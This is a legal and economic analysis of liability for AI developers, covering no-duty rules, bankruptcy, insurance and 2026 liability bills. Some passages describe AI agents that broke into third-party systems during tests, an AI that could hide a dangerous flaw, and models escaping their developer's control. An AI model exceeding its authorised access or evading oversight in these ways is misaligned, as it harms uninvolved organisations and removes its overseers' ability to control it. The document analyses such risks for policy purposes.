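Johnson & Johnson was never short of money. Tens of thousands of people claimed that its talcum powder contained asbestos and had given them cancer, which the company denies. In October 2021 it used a Texas law to split its consumer business in two, put the talc claims into a new subsidiary, and had the subsidiary file for bankruptcy. Lawyers call this the "Texas two-step". Johnson & Johnson hoped to get the protection that section 524(g) gives a bankrupt company's owners, without going bankrupt itself.

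A federal appeals court ordered the case dismissed in January 2023. Johnson & Johnson had promised to cover the subsidiary's talc debts up to about $61.5 billion, so the court held that the subsidiary was not in financial distress. The company tried again in April with an offer of $8.9 billion, and a judge dismissed that case for the same reason. In March 2025 a judge in Houston rejected a third attempt, partly because of irregularities in the vote. Johnson & Johnson then went back to fighting the claims in ordinary courts.

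The company had reason to complain that those courts treated similar claimants very differently. In 2018 a jury awarded 22 women $4.7 billion, which an appeals court cut to $2.1 billion, while other claimants lost at trial and got nothing. A trust could pay people with similar illnesses similar sums. The Institute for Legal Reform's *Unlocking the Code* argues more generally that bankruptcy is an efficient way to bring claims and assets together.

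But a class action or test trials can also treat people alike, while letting them keep pressing their claims. Bankruptcy's halt to lawsuits does little harm to a healthy company, but someone dying of mesothelioma may accept a poor offer to be paid in time. Gluck, Burch and Zimmerman, whom Geistfeld quotes, observe that many recent filers "are not even financially distressed". The first two bankruptcies over Johnson & Johnson's talc held up most talc trials for the better part of two years. The company had set aside $2 billion for the claims and raised this to $8.9 billion only after losing in the appeals court, although the number of claimants had also grown.

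Not every court is as strict. Mealey's *Asbestos Bankruptcy* (2025) reported that in November 2025 a federal judge in North Carolina again refused to dismiss two asbestos bankruptcies that began with a Texas two-step.

### Dividing the money or refusing the claims

The table shows the earlier $5 billion disaster under strict liability. Bankruptcy is assumed to consume 5 per cent of a failed firm's assets, and other legal costs are left out.

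| What happens | Victims receive | Firm loses | Precautions the firm buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duty to strangers, so only customers sue | $250 million, all to customers | $250 million | None |
| A firm with $2 billion goes bankrupt | $1.9 billion, or 38 per cent of each loss | $2 billion | A |
| A firm with $10 billion settles at 60 per cent through a subsidiary's bankruptcy | $3 billion | $3 billion | A |
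| A firm with $10 billion pays in full | $5 billion | $5 billion | A and B |

When a firm fails, a bankruptcy trust uses everything the firm has to give every victim something, whereas under a no-duty rule the firm pays strangers nothing for the harm it did them. Bankruptcy is harder to defend when a solvent firm uses it for a subsidiary. Victims still receive much more than they would under a no-duty rule, but no shortage of money justifies the discount on their claims. If managers expect that discount to exceed 25 per cent, the firm stops buying precaution B.

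Bankruptcy is still a slow and expensive way to ration compensation. Like lawsuits, it works better for severe injuries than for small losses, so a court could refuse the small claims and leave a trust to pay the serious ones if the company could not. Under that approach, Con Edison would have had to disclose its finances before Julius Strauss lost any of his compensation.

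## What frontier AI developers stand to lose without a duty to strangers

No American court appears to have decided whether a frontier AI developer owes a duty of care to people who never dealt with it. If a court followed *Strauss* and found no such duty, the developer's reason to prevent a disaster would depend largely on how much of the loss fell on people who could still sue.

### Who could still sue

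Paying customers could sue under their contracts, though those may not give them much. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), by the law firm Dickinson Wright, quotes a large provider's updated terms, which make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Other contracts are more generous. *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed uncapped indemnities in its IPO prospectus.

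An indemnity is a promise to cover somebody else's losses, and it could make the developer pay for strangers' claims indirectly. If an AI system fails in a hospital, the patients can sue the hospital, and a hospital with a broad enough indemnity from the developer could recover what it pays them. Breyer had this kind of channeling in mind. An indemnity doesn't help a victim who has no hospital or other intermediary to sue.

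Individual users also have claims. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her son, who had been talking to a chatbot. Moody's reports that a federal court in Florida let her product liability claims go ahead, including one against Google, without deciding whether any defendant was liable. She alleged that Google had built the chatbot's language model, and the court thought this could make Google liable as the maker of a defective component.

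Public authorities can sue too, but mostly for remedies other than compensation for strangers' losses. Florida's attorney general has asked a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards that a third party has approved. Such an order could force a developer to take precautions, but it would not make the developer pay the strangers it harms. American courts also generally don't let governments recover the cost of emergency services from whoever carelessly made them necessary.

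Strangers might sue under other laws, such as the federal computer-crime statute. It allows suits by anyone who loses at least $5,000 to a computer break-in, but only if the intruder acted intentionally. Dickinson Wright points out that this is hard to prove against a company that did not know what its software was doing. Negligence law covers this kind of case, but a no-duty rule would bar such claims.

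### A cyberattack and a weapon

Two hypothetical disasters, with invented figures, each do $20 billion of harm. In one, an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) shuts down hospitals and banks for days by attacking software they rely on. In the other, a criminal uses a model to make a weapon that kills about 1,650 people, with each death counted as $10 million of harm.

| Who bears the loss | Cyberattack | Weapon |
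|---|---|---|
| Business customers | $4 billion | None |
| Individual users | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Public authorities | $0.5 billion | $1 billion |
| Strangers, for death, injury and property damage | $4 billion | $16 billion |
| Strangers, for lost income and other financial loss | $11 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Most that claimants could recover under ordinary rules | $9 billion (45%) | $17.5 billion (87.5%) |
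| Most they could recover without a duty to strangers | $5 billion (25%) | $1.5 billion (7.5%) |

Most of the loss from the cyberattack is pure economic loss, which ordinary law already excludes from recovery. A no-duty rule lowers the recoverable share from 45 to 25 per cent. In the accident model, the developer would still take precaution A, which costs a fifth of the harm it prevents, but would not take precaution B, which costs three-quarters, under either rule. For the weapon, the share drops from 87.5 to 7.5 per cent, and the developer gives up both precautions. A rule like the one in *Strauss* would therefore reduce precautions most where AI kills people who have no connection with the developer.

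Some of these shares assume that claimants would recover more than courts might allow. Julius Strauss lost even though he had a contract with Con Edison, and a court that followed Kaye closely might also reject a claim over a ChatGPT subscriber who died in the attack. Contracts could also cut the business customers' claims after the cyberattack from $4 billion to $500 million. The recoverable share would then be 27.5 per cent with a duty to strangers and 7.5 per cent without one, so the decision to take precaution A would depend on strangers' claims in the cyberattack too.

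The victims of the weapon would also have trouble winning. They would have to show that the developer was careless about its safeguards and that better ones would have stopped the criminal, who might have used a rival's model instead.

### Whether a developer could pay $20 billion

None of this matters much if the developer couldn't pay anyway. Trout, whose employer sells AI insurance, asked which developers could survive a $20 billion judgment. He chose that sum because it is roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. The largest single policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, are in the low billions, and a few companies hold several of them.

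By his 2025 figures, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars, so he thought it extremely unlikely that losing $20 billion would ruin any of them. He thought a loss that size would probably bankrupt most start-ups, whose value lies in algorithms and in staff who can leave. He saw Anthropic as a possible exception because investors might rescue it. He was unsure about OpenAI, and thought Elon Musk's xAI was safer than most because it had a very rich backer and a large supercomputer.

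Anthropic has since become much richer. Its revenue for January to September 2026 was $33 billion, according to Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge*, compared with about $2 billion a year in Trout's figures. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that it had $131 billion on hand before the share sale. It then raised more than $100 billion from the public and other technology companies. At the close of its first day of trading, 19 November, its outstanding shares were worth about $1.3 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*.

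OpenAI is still private. The Paypers cites a source who put its annualised revenue at $50 billion in October, and says it was seeking investment at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. xAI is now part of Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which raised more than $80 billion when it listed in June.

| Developer | Could it pay $20 billion? Trout, 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon | Yes | Yes |
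| Anthropic | Doubtful, unless investors put in more | Yes, from cash |
| OpenAI | Unclear | Probably, if investors stay willing |
| xAI | More likely than most start-ups | Probably, if SpaceX stands behind it |
| Smaller start-ups, such as Mistral and Cohere | Probably not | Probably not |

These answers are uncertain, partly because a parent company doesn't automatically owe what its subsidiary owes, as *Bestfoods* showed, so victims may be unable to collect from the rest of the group. A developer's value could also collapse in the week of a disaster, just when it needed to raise money.

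If a developer went bankrupt, victims might have to share its remaining assets with suppliers. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $807 billion on computing over the coming decade, although some of that is conditional, according to a New York Times count in The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. Suppose a bankrupt developer had $100 billion left and owed $50 billion to victims and $150 billion to suppliers for broken contracts. If both groups ranked equally, the victims would get half of what they were owed.

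Still, the largest developers can now pay for much bigger disasters than they could in 2025. A no-duty rule would therefore harm safety more now, because it would excuse them from damages they could have paid.

Trout doubts that limited assets are the main problem. He guesses that the heads of OpenAI and xAI wouldn't behave differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash, because they believe they are in a race for an enormous prize. He may be right about their largest decisions. But a 1 per cent yearly chance of a $20 billion judgment is an expected loss of $200 million a year, which would pay for a great deal of testing, even if it looks small beside the company's revenue.

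### What insurers will cover

Trout's $20 billion is a ceiling drawn from other industries, and AI developers can buy far less cover than that. In October 2025, Insurance Journal relayed a report that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one source said the real figure was much lower. Munich Re, one of the largest reinsurers, offers up to $50 million against errors by AI models, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. Start-ups backed by the Lloyd's of London market also sell specialist policies. The head of one, Testudo, says that developers would buy billions of dollars of cover but nobody sells it. Testudo would profit from a bigger market, so his remark is better evidence of what is on sale than of how much cover developers need.

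Ordinary business insurance is becoming less certain to cover harms from AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. As Insurance Journal (2026) describes them, the broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and harms such as defamation from a general liability policy. Another removes only defamation and similar harms, and the third applies to injury and damage from a company's products or finished work. The insurer Berkley went further and introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that protect directors and professionals.

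It is unclear how many insurers will use these exclusions. A Verisk vice president who helped write the standard forms didn't know how many had adopted them by July. *The coverage gap*, by the newsletter writer aicentral, reports that AIG told a state regulator it had "no plans to implement" such exclusions. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told insurers that if they exclude AI, it will recommend that clients go elsewhere. Aon, another broker, estimates that more than 90 per cent of insured AI risks fall under policies that don't mention AI, which leaves room for disputes over coverage after a loss.

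Even a policy without an AI exclusion would cover little of the loss in either of the $20 billion disasters. Trout notes that existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts and the failure of critical infrastructure, which could rule out coverage for both a foreign state's attack and the stoppage of banks and hospitals. Insurers also limit what they pay for any one error. If a company with a $5 million limit per claim loses the data of 100,000 customers, and they file 50 lawsuits, the insurer pays at most $5 million in total.

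Aon's Kevin Kalinich says insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company. They worry more that a fault in one widely used model could produce thousands of claims at once. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that no single insurer, and possibly not even the whole industry, could cover a catastrophic incident, according to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic*. Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from investors' lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is.

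A rich developer without insurance has a good reason to be careful, because it would pay any damages with its own money. Anthropic has already had to use its own money on a smaller scale, because its insurance didn't fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. But when a developer is uninsured, no insurer has much reason to inspect its precautions.

### Reasons for care that do not depend on damages

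The best argument that developers would stay careful under a no-duty rule is that a disaster would lower the value of their shares. If a disaster cut Anthropic's first-day value by a tenth, its owners would lose $130 billion, more than six times the $20 billion of harm. In the accident model, an owner with that much to lose would buy both precautions even if nobody could sue.

That argument counts some of the damages twice, though. PG&E's shares collapsed partly because investors expected it to pay for the houses it had burned, and a no-duty rule would remove that part of the fall. Investors must also find out who was to blame. A no-duty ruling would make that harder, because an early dismissal would keep the developer's documents private, protecting its reputation as well as its money. A careless release can also raise the share price as long as nothing goes wrong.

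Customers can punish a developer quickly by leaving. Two customers supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, and many of its large clients have no long-term contract, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. But customers care most about failures that affect them, and a bank loses nothing directly when a stranger uses the same model to make a weapon. Trout argues that competition already rewards developers for fixing false answers, because buyers notice them, but gives little reward for preventing a rare catastrophe.

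A disaster would also hurt the reputation of every other developer. Trout thinks this should lead them to police one another, as nuclear operators did after Three Mile Island, though each would still be tempted to leave the expense to its rivals. But a shared reputation also gives companies a reason to keep quiet. Trout recounts that when the owner of the damaged plant sued the manufacturer, embarrassing facts about both began to come out. Other plant owners pressed them to settle, and they did.

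Staff have power because California doesn't enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. More than 700 OpenAI employees threatened to leave in 2023, but they did it to bring back the chief executive the board had removed, not to slow the company down. Many Anthropic employees now own very valuable shares, which gives them a stake in the company's growth and survival.

Regulators can require precautions whether or not victims can sue, and prosecutors can threaten managers with charges even if those managers don't fear damages. PG&E's guilty pleas to manslaughter show that a company can face criminal charges for carelessness. Computer-crime laws are less useful because they require intent, though two senators have proposed a bill to change that.

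Many researchers think the present incentives are too weak. In a survey that Trout cites, 70 per cent of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have higher priority. They weren't asked to weigh its cost against the harm it would prevent, so their answers don't establish that developers spend too little. But developers say competition limits what they can do. thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying the company will accept outside evaluators but won't slow development unless the whole industry does.

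### Agents inside other organisations' systems

In 2026 developers' agents broke into the systems of organisations that had not agreed to be tested. OpenAI has acknowledged that its agents compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and says it has notified "dozens of third parties" about similar incidents. Independent researchers also blamed its agents for an attack on RubyGems, a public software library, which had to stop accepting new accounts. OpenAI says it is investigating that attack. Dickinson Wright adds that agents targeted an Australian government health website and scanned the United Nations' site more than 16,500 times. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, and its prospectus cites recent cybersecurity incidents as a warning, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns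 of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

Many of the organisations these agents targeted were strangers in that they hadn't hired the agents, and some may have had no contract with the developer. If courts denied a duty to strangers, organisations without a contract would have to prove intent or find another kind of claim.

Without a court order, OpenAI slowed its development and held back a model that didn't meet its safety standards, and Anthropic delayed training a powerful model over security concerns. This supports the view that reputation, regulators and companies' own principles lead them to take some of the precautions that liability would otherwise encourage.

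But this support is limited, because the agents had already done the damage. Those pressures had not produced enough care beforehand to prevent several break-ins. The developers also acted while they could still expect lawsuits. A nonprofit has sued OpenAI under California's computer-crime and unfair-competition laws, and OpenAI's defence cites the slowdown and the model it held back. Fear of losing in court may therefore have contributed to the pause. The known losses were also tiny compared with a $20 billion disaster, so developers could afford to respond well, and nobody has yet seen how one responds when the cost could ruin it.

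### Three ranges of harm

The effect of a no-duty rule depends on the size of the disaster. The table shows this for a developer with $250 billion to lose, applying the shares from the weapon example to increasingly large harms. It assumes that every valid claim succeeds and leaves out the developer's other reasons to take care.

| Harm | Paid if strangers can sue | Paid if they cannot | Precautions the rule removes |
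|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $17.5 billion (87.5%) | $1.5 billion (7.5%) | A and B |
| $1 trillion | $250 billion (25%) | $75 billion (7.5%) | A |
| $5 trillion | $250 billion (5%) | $250 billion (5%) | None, because the developer buys neither anyway |
| Human extinction | Nothing | Nothing | None |

Denying a duty of care changes incentives most when the developer could have paid for all the harm. Liability would then have covered nearly all of the harm, and the ruling removes almost all of that liability. A small start-up can no longer pay in full once the harm reaches a few million dollars, while the richest developers may still be able to when it exceeds $100 billion.

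Once the harm exceeds the developer's assets, liability is already too weak to induce expensive precautions, and barring strangers' claims weakens deterrence less. For a $1 trillion harm, it still cuts the developer's payment from $250 billion to $75 billion. For a $5 trillion harm, customers, users and public authorities could take everything the developer had, so barring strangers would change who got the money but not how careful the developer was.

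Some AI researchers think advanced systems could cause human extinction, and Anthropic's prospectus mentions "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". No court would be left to award damages after an extinction, so a duty of care would have no direct effect on that risk. Trout suggests it could have an indirect effect, because if the same failures can cause both catastrophes and extinction, a developer that works to avoid paying damages for catastrophes will also reduce the chance of extinction.

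How far that is true depends on the precaution. Better control over agents that break out of a test might help against both a $20 billion cyberattack and a system that nobody can shut down. A filter that blocks instructions for making a chemical weapon would prevent many deaths but would do little to stop a model that had escaped its developer's control.

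## Laws and proposals that shrink or enlarge liability for AI catastrophes

Legislatures can decide what AI developers owe to strangers before any court does. In 2026 an Illinois bill would have freed developers from most liability for the largest disasters, while several members of Congress wanted to make it easier to sue developers. Scholars have also proposed ways to charge developers for catastrophes whose damages none of them could afford.

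### The Illinois shield

State senator Bill Cunningham filed SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), in February 2026. Under the bill, a developer would not be liable for "critical harms" unless the developer caused them intentionally or recklessly. The bill defines a critical harm as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, that a frontier model caused or materially helped to cause in one of two ways. Either someone made or used a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or the model, acting without meaningful human involvement, did something that would be a crime if a person did it.

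To qualify, the developer had to publish a safety protocol, follow that protocol until it released the model, and then publish a summary of its test results. It could skip these steps if it foresaw no material difference between the model and one it had already evaluated in a similar way.

Unlike *Strauss*, SB 3444's liability shield made no exception for the developer's own customers. In the earlier example of a weapon that kills about 1,650 people, a no-duty rule reduced the recoverable share from 87.5 to 7.5 per cent. SB 3444 would have reduced it to zero if the developer was careless but not reckless.

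Below the thresholds, ordinary law still applied. The table shows what a careless developer would owe for property damage if every owner could sue and nobody was seriously hurt.

| Property damage | Ordinary liability | SB 3444 | A $1 billion cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $900 million | $900 million | $900 million | $900 million |
| $1.6 billion | $1.6 billion | Nothing | $1 billion |
| $20 billion | $20 billion | Nothing | $1 billion |

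SB 3444 could let a developer pay less because it did more damage, which a liability cap never does. Suppose a developer has a 1 per cent yearly chance of causing a $1.6 billion accident, and a shut-off system costing $1 million a year would halve the damage. The system would prevent $8 million of expected harm a year, so it easily passes the Hand test. But it would also bring the accident below the bill's threshold, so the developer would spend $1 million a year on the system and take on $8 million a year in expected liability.

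Few developers could predict the size of a disaster that precisely, and a court might well call it reckless to leave out a shut-off system for this reason. The more realistic problem is that a developer would save little in damages by taking any precaution against very large accidents. The threshold would also have made trials strange, because the developer would try to prove that it had seriously injured at least 100 people. Proof of a hundredth victim would defeat the other 99 victims' claims. Judge Meyer complained that under *Strauss* responsibility shrank as the number of victims grew, and that complaint fits SB 3444 even better.

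### Published plans in place of damages

OpenAI testified for the bill. A spokesperson said the company supported the bill's approach because it reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). OpenAI also told CBS News that states should adopt consistent safety rules, with penalties for companies that broke them (*Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes*).

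Replacing damages with published plans has a better justification than the one OpenAI gave. A plan takes effect before an accident, and nobody has to prove what caused a disaster to enforce it. It could also influence a developer facing a loss so far above its assets that damages no longer matter. Immunity can also work as a reward, much as a negligence rule rewards a firm for taking due care. A developer that expects to pay $20 million a year in damages would spend up to that much each year on precautions that earned it immunity.

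The reward is useful only if someone other than the developer decides what earns it. SB 3444 required the developer to describe its tests, danger thresholds and precautions, but set no minimum for any of them. In the $5 billion example, a developer could have promised and taken precaution A and left out precaution B. The plan also had to explain how the developer would watch for harm after release, but the duty to follow the plan covered only the period before release.

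A developer could also gain immunity by agreeing to be bound by safety requirements under the European Union's AI Act, which it would not have written itself, or by letting a federal agency test its models. It did not have to fix the problems the agency found.

Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that a company's state of mind typically doesn't matter when it engages in a highly dangerous activity, and that intent would be very hard to prove in cases involving AI. Anthropic, which competes with OpenAI, called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That was an overstatement, because reckless developers would still have been liable, but it was accurate for most accidents, which result from carelessness rather than recklessness.

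OpenAI retreated in May, telling the Illinois Senate "we do not support the liability safe harbor", according to a report reproduced in Miller (2026), *It’s just a bill*. OpenAI explained that it had backed the bill as a step towards consistent national standards and had said nothing about the shield. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the bill's text, because the safety plans were mainly conditions for getting the shield, and a developer that ignored them would simply have kept its ordinary liability.

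The Illinois Senate never voted on SB 3444. The bill went back to the Assignments committee on May 22 (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026), and the legislation tracker BillTrack50 (2026) lists no later action.

Illinois passed SB 315 instead, with OpenAI's endorsement. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, it requires published safety frameworks, incident reports and a yearly audit by an independent third party. Legal Examiner notes that only the attorney general can enforce the law, which takes effect in January 2027, and that injured people must still rely on existing negligence and product liability law, which SB 315 leaves in place.

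### Bills that would help victims sue

The day after Cunningham filed his bill, another Illinois senator introduced one that would expand liability instead. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (2026) would let people sue developers over defective designs, inadequate warnings and broken express warranties. It resembles a federal bill, the AI LEAD Act, which senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025.

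The AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products and create a right to sue their developers in federal court. A law firm's summary on Mondaq lists claims for defective design, failure to warn, breach of an express warranty and strict liability. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, the strict liability covers only unreasonably dangerous defects that were present when the developer deployed the system. A developer would therefore not be liable for every harm its model caused. A claimant alleging a defective design would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative was feasible, which is close to showing that the developer omitted a worthwhile precaution.

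Two other provisions could raise the recoverable share. The first would bar developers from using their terms of service to waive customers' rights or unreasonably limit liability. The second would let a business that merely used the AI system ask to leave the lawsuit if the developer was solvent and within the court's reach, which would steer claims towards the company best placed to make the model safer. The bill would also apply to harm done before it became law, which could compensate past victims but couldn't change the precautions developers took before that harm.

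A broader draft bill, which Senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026, would let people sue developers for financial harm as well as for injury and property damage (Stone 2026, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability*). If the draft let strangers recover all $11 billion of their financial loss in the $20 billion cyberattack discussed earlier, the recoverable share would rise from 45 to 100 per cent, though rivals would have gained some of the lost income.

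Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act in October 2026 to address break-ins like those that developers' agents committed that year. MeriTalk reports that the bill would make developers civilly and criminally liable if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to build in reasonable safeguards. For developers, it would replace the existing computer-crime statute's intent requirement with a standard much closer to negligence.

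A victim of hacking would then have a claim whether or not courts recognised a duty to strangers. The existing statute also counts revenue lost when a break-in interrupts a service. If the new claims kept that definition, a hospital whose systems an agent shut down could recover lost income that negligence law normally excludes. But the bill would not help victims of a chemical weapon.

Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act addresses strangers most directly, by making it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) dates the draft's release to October 7. How much such a law would change incentives depends on which obstacle it removes. An explicit duty would prevent courts from denying that a duty exists, as the court did in *Strauss*, but the victims of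 the weapon would also need an easier way to show that better safeguards would have stopped the criminal.

By mid-October 2026, Congress had passed none of these proposals or any other federal AI law, and it was out of session until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Anthropic was circulating its own draft law, which would let the government block a dangerous model with a judge's approval. That power could stop a developer that isn't deterred by damages because it couldn't pay them, but only if officials recognised the danger in time.

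### Court rulings on people who are not users

Until Congress or a state legislates, the courts decide whether a developer owes a duty to non-users, and no American court appears to have settled the question. *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the Florida chatbot case, concerned a user's death.

Non-users have sued for defamation, but these cases do not settle whether AI developers owe non-users a duty of care. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia trial court ruled against a radio host who sued after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the host had been accused of embezzlement. Defamation law protects a person's reputation whether or not he has dealt with the speaker, so the court could decide the case on what a reader would have believed, whether OpenAI was at fault and whether the host had suffered any loss.

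*St. Clair v. X.AI Holdings* may come closer. *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (Stone, 2026) describes a woman's claim that a chatbot altered photographs of her into sexually explicit images at other people's request. She sued only the developer, on grounds including negligence and defective design. The case is in federal court in New York, and if New York law governs, the developer could cite *Strauss*. But her complaint concerns images of one identifiable person, so a court could let her case proceed without deciding what a developer would owe to an entire city.

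*Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public* (Schonander and MacCarthy, 2026) mentions one settlement among the defamation and wrongful-death suits against AI companies. Settlements pay victims but don't clarify the law, so it may stay unclear for years even if many people sue.

### Punitive damages for a near miss

Even if a developer owes strangers a duty of care, it can't pay more in damages than it has. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who has worked with state lawmakers on AI liability bills, proposes that courts award punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals the risk of a disaster too large for the developer to compensate. These would be added to ordinary compensation and based on how much worse the accident could have been.

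Suppose a failing in a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion loss. The expected harm is $100 million. The same failing has a 1 in 100 chance of causing an accident that the developer can pay for. If it must pay an extra $10 billion whenever that smaller accident happens, its expected payment is also $100 million:

*$1 trillion × (1/10,000) ÷ (1/100) = $10 billion*

Strictly, the court should charge only for the damages the developer could not pay after the catastrophe itself. A developer with $250 billion would already expect to pay $25 million, so the right award would be $7.5 billion.

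The punitive award can change what a developer does. Suppose a developer has $20 billion, the smaller accident would do $50 million of harm, and fixing the failing would cost $20 million. Under ordinary strict liability, the developer expects to pay $500,000 for the smaller accident and $2 million for the catastrophe, so it leaves the failing alone. With the punitive award, it expects to pay about $100 million more, so it fixes the failing.

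A court would need to know only the ratio of the two probabilities, which in this example is one catastrophe for every 100 smaller accidents. The agent break-ins of 2026 are the kind of event Weil has in mind, because the developers could easily pay for them. If experts thought that the same poor containment would cause one $1 trillion catastrophe for every 100,000 break-ins, the extra award would be $10 million for each break-in.

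The most serious objection to Weil's proposal is that a catastrophe may happen without a smaller accident first. An AI system might hide a dangerous flaw until nobody could stop it, and a weapon might work the first time. Weil accepts that his proposal does little about such risks and that they need other policies. Developers could also try to prevent the small accidents while leaving the large danger in place. In principle this would not save them money, because the award for each remaining accident should rise as such accidents become rarer, but a developer would gain if the court didn't notice that they had.

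Critics also doubt that juries can estimate these risks. If there were one catastrophe for every ten accidents, the right award would be $100 billion, while at one for every 1,000 it would be $1 billion. AI experts' estimates differ by at least that hundredfold. Weil answers that any policy on catastrophic risk needs such estimates, and that ignoring the risk amounts to setting it at zero. That reply is fair when everybody agrees the risk is substantial, but weaker when a jury might set the figure a hundred times too high, which could put a useful company out of business over a minor accident.

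Existing law is another obstacle. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, but Weil would allow them without either. The Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of at least ten times the compensation would satisfy due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair treatment. If an accident led to $50 million in compensation, a $10 billion punitive award would be 200 times that amount.

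Weil thinks a statute could address much of the fairness concern by warning developers how courts would calculate the award. The Supreme Court has also sometimes looked beyond the harm that occurred. In *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993), it let stand a $10 million award alongside $19,000 in compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more damage. But that defendant had acted in bad faith. The later ruling against punishing defendants for harm to people outside the lawsuit is also harder to overcome, because nearly all the victims of a catastrophe would be outside the lawsuit.

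The developer must also be able to pay the award, and most start-ups could not. Weil would therefore require developers to carry insurance, with more coverage for more dangerous models.

### Insurance from the state or a specialist

Trout's first proposal would make the government the insurer of last resort, covering losses that private insurers could not, and would require every frontier AI developer to pay it a yearly fee based on risk. If a developer had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion loss, its fee would be $100 million. A precaution that halved the chance would save the developer $50 million a year, even if no accident had yet happened.

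Trout would estimate the risk by surveying experts, including the developers. The survey would reward answers that were more common than respondents had predicted, which in theory makes honesty the best strategy. He suggests spending the fees on safety research and using developers' contributions to decide which projects get the most public money.

The survey can discourage lying, but it can't correct a mistake that most of the experts share. There may never be enough catastrophes to check their estimates against. Politicians might also make the fees uniform, as Congress did with the vaccine tax, which would remove the reward for taking care.

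His second proposal is more modest. Governments would require developers to insure against catastrophic harm but leave routine claims to the ordinary market. He would design the rule to encourage a specialist insurer, perhaps one that developers own jointly, like the nuclear industry's mutual insurers. He would not let a developer rely on an insurer that it owned alone and covered nobody else, because this would only move the developer's money from one account to another.

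Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who study cyber insurance, doubt that insurers would make AI much safer. Cyber insurers struggled to improve their customers' security by charging careless companies more, though many people had expected them to succeed. They had little reliable data on which safeguards worked, hackers kept changing their methods, and insurers often relied on questionnaires that customers filled in themselves. After a break-in, the victim's lawyers frequently kept technical findings confidential for fear of lawsuits, so insurers could not learn from them. Insurers of AI would face similar problems with newer technology.

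Cyber insurers did have some effect after ransomware losses rose, when many began to require extra login checks. That fits the evidence from Michigan's fuel tanks, where insurers could easily see the feature they were charging for. Trout's narrow mandate also answers part of the criticism. A cyber insurer with thousands of small customers can't study each of them closely, but a joint insurer with five or six very large ones could keep engineers inside their companies, though it would still need to know which precautions work.

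### Dividing the loss among everyone who raised the risk

Friedman's sharing rule suits disasters that several organisations could have prevented. It divides a loss according to how much each side's actions raised the probability of the accident. Suppose a developer's agent adds three percentage points to the chance that an attack shuts down a hospital, and the hospital's outdated software adds one. If the hospital lost $40 million, the developer would pay $30 million and the hospital would bear the other $10 million. A negligence rule would give a careful developer no reason to limit how many agents it ran, while strict liability with no reduction for the hospital's part would give the hospital little reason to update its software.

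Bystanders killed by a chemical weapon did nothing to raise the risk, so they should bear none of the loss. But if the loss were divided between the developer and the criminal, and the criminal had no money, the victims would go largely uncompensated. A court would have to decide whether the developer must also pay the criminal's share.

### Comparing the proposals

| Proposal | Share of a catastrophe the developer pays for | Effect on the scale of AI development | Administrative cost |
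|---|---|---|---|
| SB 3444 | None, unless reckless | Subsidises it | Low, apart from disputes over the thresholds |
| AI LEAD Act | Up to its assets, if victims prove a defect | Small, since a model without defects owes nothing | High, because claims need expert evidence |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | More for hacking, no change for weapons | Discourages agents without safeguards | Moderate, plus the cost of prosecutions |
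| Draft CLAIM Act | More of strangers' losses, up to its assets | Depends on the standard of fault | More lawsuits |
| Weil's punitive damages | All of it in principle, if smaller accidents happen first | Taxes models that could do great harm | High for each case, but few cases |
| Trout's state insurer | All of it in principle, through yearly fees | Taxes risk directly | Yearly estimates for every developer |
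| Trout's insurance mandate | Its assets plus its cover | Taxes risk, if insurers can measure it | Inspections, paid for through premiums |
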